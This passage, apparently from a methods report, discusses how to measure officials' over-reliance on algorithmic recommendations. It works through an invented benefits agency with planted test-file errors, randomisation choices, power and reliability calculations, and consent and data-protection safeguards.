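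The X-ray machines in this study had no automated explosive detection, so the study measures vigilance, not reliance on advice. An experiment with fingerprint examiners comes closer to measuring reliance. Examiners use software that searches a database and returns a list of possible matches, with the most probable at the top. Dror and Wertheim changed the position of the matching print in thousands of these lists, then gave the lists to 23 examiners as part of their normal casework. A 2012 journal article on the experiment reported that examiners were more likely to declare a false match with a print at the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

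The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), a crime laboratory in Texas, puts mock cases into its ordinary workflow, so analysts do not know whether a case is real. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, this requires case managers who act as a buffer between analysts and the people requesting tests. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes an analysis of the laboratory's records on 20,494 fingerprint samples that 17 examiners handled in 2018, using computer searches. Researchers could link each examiner's mistakes in mock cases to these records, though 17 examiners are too few for a precise estimate.

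### How few linked studies of algorithmic advice exist

No published study appears to have measured officials' over-reliance on software in an experiment and then linked the results to the same officials' real decisions with and without the software. The closest studies each lack part of this design. Angelova and colleagues matched bail judges' court records to their survey answers rather than to results from a behavioural test. Dror and Wertheim manipulated the software's output during examiners' real work, but did not first measure how each examiner responded to wrong advice in a separate task.

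Researchers outside the study of algorithms have combined a personal measure with a live intervention. Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2025), in *Personalities and public sector performance*, matched Pakistani health workers' personality scores to their performance during a reform of incentives. According to slides by Callen (2014), the project gave health inspectors smartphones and randomised the change by district. Inspectors with higher personality scores responded more strongly to the reform. A similar study of algorithmic advice would replace the personality questionnaire with files containing planted errors, and the smartphones with recommendations.

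Practical obstacles probably explain much of the gap. Researchers need access to staff as well as records, and many agencies never store what the software recommended. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, calls for researchers to collect the algorithm's outputs and descriptions of how advisers used them.

### A study in an invented benefits agency

An agency employs 60 caseworkers who approve or refuse hardship payments. It has bought software that will recommend approval or refusal. It wants to know how much the recommendations will change decisions, and whether caseworkers who miss errors in test files will also over-rely on the software at work.

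For the six months before launch, the agency runs the software but hides the output, as in the silent deployment Wang and Baiocchi describe. For every claim, the system stores the recommendation, the facts behind it and the software version.

Researchers use these records to build a model to estimate the chance that a particular caseworker, working unaided, would approve a particular claim, given the claimant's recorded income, savings and circumstances. The model combines each caseworker's own pattern with the office average, relying more on the average for caseworkers with few past decisions. If it gives an 80% chance of approval and the hidden recommendation is to refuse, the predicted chance of agreement is 20%. The researchers test the model on decisions from the last month before launch, which they leave out when fitting it. If the model is accurate, caseworkers' decisions should match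 the hidden recommendation in about 70% of the claims with a predicted agreement of about 70%.

The model's predictions also make it possible to measure what Raji and Liu call responsiveness, the chance that an official follows the advice in a disagreement. If *u* is a caseworker's unaided agreement rate, *r* is responsiveness, and nobody moves away from the advice, then

agreement with advice = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *r*.

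Rearranging gives

*r* = (agreement with advice − *u*) ÷ (1 − *u*).

The model is more useful for averages than for single claims, because it lacks information that only the caseworker has. It can also go out of date. If the government raises the savings limit after launch, caseworkers will approve more claims whatever the software recommends. The study therefore needs caseworkers to decide some live claims without advice, to check whether the model still predicts unaided decisions correctly.

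### Test files and live claims

Before launch, each caseworker decides 24 anonymised claims from another region. Two senior officers have already judged each claim independently and reached the same answer, which is treated as correct. Each caseworker sees a correct recommendation in eight claims, a wrong one in eight and none in eight, assigned at random. Every wrong recommendation contradicts something in the claim file. In one, for example, the software has counted the same savings account twice.

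One caseworker follows five of the eight wrong recommendations, or 62.5%. Colleagues who saw the same eight files without advice made the same mistakes 25% of the time. The caseworker's over-reliance score is the difference, 37.5 percentage points. This score adjusts for the difficulty of the files but not for the caseworker's own ability, which can be estimated only roughly from the eight files the caseworker judged without advice.

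After launch, the system shows the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of each caseworker's next 100 claims and hides it in the rest. The same caseworker has these results:

| | Advice shown (50 claims) | Advice hidden (50 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual agreement | 84% | 70% |
| Unaided agreement predicted by the model | 73% | 69% |
| Difference | 11 points | 1 point |

The simple effect of showing the advice is 84 − 70, or 14 points. But the advice happened to appear on claims where this caseworker was more likely to agree anyway. Allowing for that reduces the effect to 11 − 1, or 10 points. Without advice, the caseworker would have agreed in about 74% of those claims, so responsiveness is 10 ÷ 26, or 38%.

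A data office outside the research team gives each caseworker a code, or pseudonym, that replaces their name in both data sets. The researchers can then compare one caseworker's 37.5 points from the test files with the same person's 10 points from live work, and do the same for the other 59 caseworkers.

The 10 points measure influence, which is not always over-reliance, because much of the advice is right. To find over-reliance at work, senior officers have to recheck claims without seeing the recommendation. If the software is wrong in 10% of the 6,000 claims, each caseworker sees only about five wrong recommendations, too few for an individual score. Researchers could instead compare the 30 caseworkers who did worst on the planted errors with the other 30. Each group would have about 150 claims with a wrong recommendation shown and 150 with one hidden. If caseworkers' decisions matched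 the wrong recommendation in about 40% of these claims, the study could reliably detect only a gap in over-reliance of about 22 points or more between the groups.

### Randomising by official or by case

The agency could instead give 30 caseworkers the advice in every claim and 30 in none. The cost in precision depends on how alike one person's decisions are. An intra-official correlation of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation in agreement comes from lasting differences between caseworkers. With 60 caseworkers and 100 claims each,

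effective decisions = 6,000 ÷ [1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05] = 6,000 ÷ 5.95 ≈ 1,008.

The 6,000 real decisions therefore contain about as much information as 1,008 independent ones, or 504 in each group. For an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level, starting from 70% agreement, the effect has to be at least

2.8 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 504) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 percentage points. Extra claims hardly help. With 200 claims per caseworker, the effective number rises only to 1,096, whereas doubling the number of caseworkers would double it.

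Randomising by claim lets researchers compare each caseworker with himself or herself, which removes the lasting differences between people. There are then 3,000 claims on each side, and the smallest detectable effect is

2.8 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.95 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.03,

or 3 points, at the risk of spillover between claims. The 3 points apply to the average effect among these 60 people. A conclusion about caseworkers in general would be less precise, because another 60 might respond differently.

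Randomising by claim also helps when linking the experiment to the case records. If half the caseworkers never saw the advice, researchers could measure a response to it for only 30 people, and would have to rely entirely on the model and the earlier records to estimate what those 30 would have done without it.

### Whether a real link would show

Suppose that over-reliance in the test files and responsiveness at work have a true correlation of 0.5, a fairly strong relationship. Chance affects both scores, so the correlation in the data will be smaller. If the test-file score has a reliability of 0.6 and the work score 0.7,

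expected correlation = 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.32.

With 60 caseworkers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from about 0.08 to 0.53. The agency could conclude that there is some link, but could not tell whether it is almost negligible or strong. Halving the interval's width would take about 230 caseworkers, so several agencies might have to run the same study and pool their results.

Even these reliabilities are optimistic. Eight planted errors give a reliability of about 0.6 only if caseworkers differ a lot, with a standard deviation of around 20 points in their true rates of following wrong advice. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Buser and colleagues found accurate for airport screeners, gives the effect of making a test *k* times as long:

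new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability].

Doubling the planted errors to 16 would raise the reliability from 0.6 to 0.75.

The work score is harder to improve. With 50 claims on each side, chance gives each caseworker's simple difference in agreement a standard error of about 9 percentage points. For a reliability of 0.7, true responses must then have a standard deviation of 14 points across caseworkers. If that standard deviation is only 8 points, the reliability falls to 0.43, the expected correlation to 0.25, and the lower end of the confidence interval to about zero. Raising the reliability to 0.7 would then take around 300 claims per caseworker, rather than 100. The model of unaided decisions can reduce this number by accounting for some of the chance differences between claims.

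A correlation would not show that carelessness with the test files causes over-reliance at work, because caseworkers with the heaviest caseloads might rush through both the test files and their real cases. Recording each person's workload and giving everyone protected time for the test files would help separate these explanations.

### Consent and staff surveillance

Caseworkers may find it hard to refuse a request from their manager, so researchers from outside the agency should ask for consent instead. They should ask separately about the test files and the link to work records, and should not tell managers who refused. Refusals weaken the study, however. If only 40 of the 60 caseworkers agree, the interval around a correlation of 0.32 widens to between about 0.01 and 0.58, and those who agree may be more confident in their work than those who refused.

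Claimants are also part of the trial, and asking each of them for consent could delay urgent payments. An independent ethics committee should approve the study in advance, and the agency should publish a notice explaining it. Every claimant must still get a full decision from a caseworker and keep the right to appeal. An independent reviewer should have the power to stop the trial if early results show that displaying or hiding the advice causes more wrongful refusals.

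Managers looking for someone to blame would be tempted to use a list of caseworkers ranked by over-reliance. Buser and colleagues report that some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their results with artificial threats. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when scores have consequences for individuals. A score based on eight planted errors falls well short. Its standard error is about 16 percentage points, so a caseworker who follows half the wrong recommendations could have a true rate from about 20% to 80%. The researchers should keep individual scores confidential and give the agency only group results, under a written agreement that rules out disciplinary use.

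### Planted errors, observation and data protection

A planted error in a real claim could leave a family without money for food. Lee and colleagues avoided a similar harm in their admissions trial by randomising which of two equally accurate models officers saw. The benefits agency can confine its deliberate errors to the test files and study the software's natural mistakes in live work. If it also wants hidden test cases, it should use fictitious claimants, block any payment, and have someone outside the team track each case, much as Houston's case managers do. The fictitious claims would still take time from real ones, so the agency should limit their number and schedule them for quiet periods.

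Officials may also behave differently because they know researchers are studying them. In Karnataka, researchers tested for this by visiting a random half of the clinics less often, and found that visit frequency did not affect absence. In the benefits agency, the greater risk is that a session full of planted errors makes caseworkers suspicious of the software for weeks. The researchers could spread the sessions at random over the three months before launch. If caseworkers who took the test last respond least to the live advice, the session has probably changed their behaviour. Staff should know from the start that the study exists and that some test files contain errors, but not which ones.

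Records in which codes replace names are still personal data under European data protection law if somebody can trace them back to a person. The agency therefore needs a legal basis for using them that is separate from the caseworkers' agreement to take part. It should also assess the privacy risks before it starts. In an office of 60, a job grade, an age and a part-time contract may be enough to identify someone. The data office should therefore remove details that the analysis does not need, take names and free text out of the claims, and let researchers use the data only on a secure server. It should store the key that connects codes to names separately and delete it once the researchers have checked the link.
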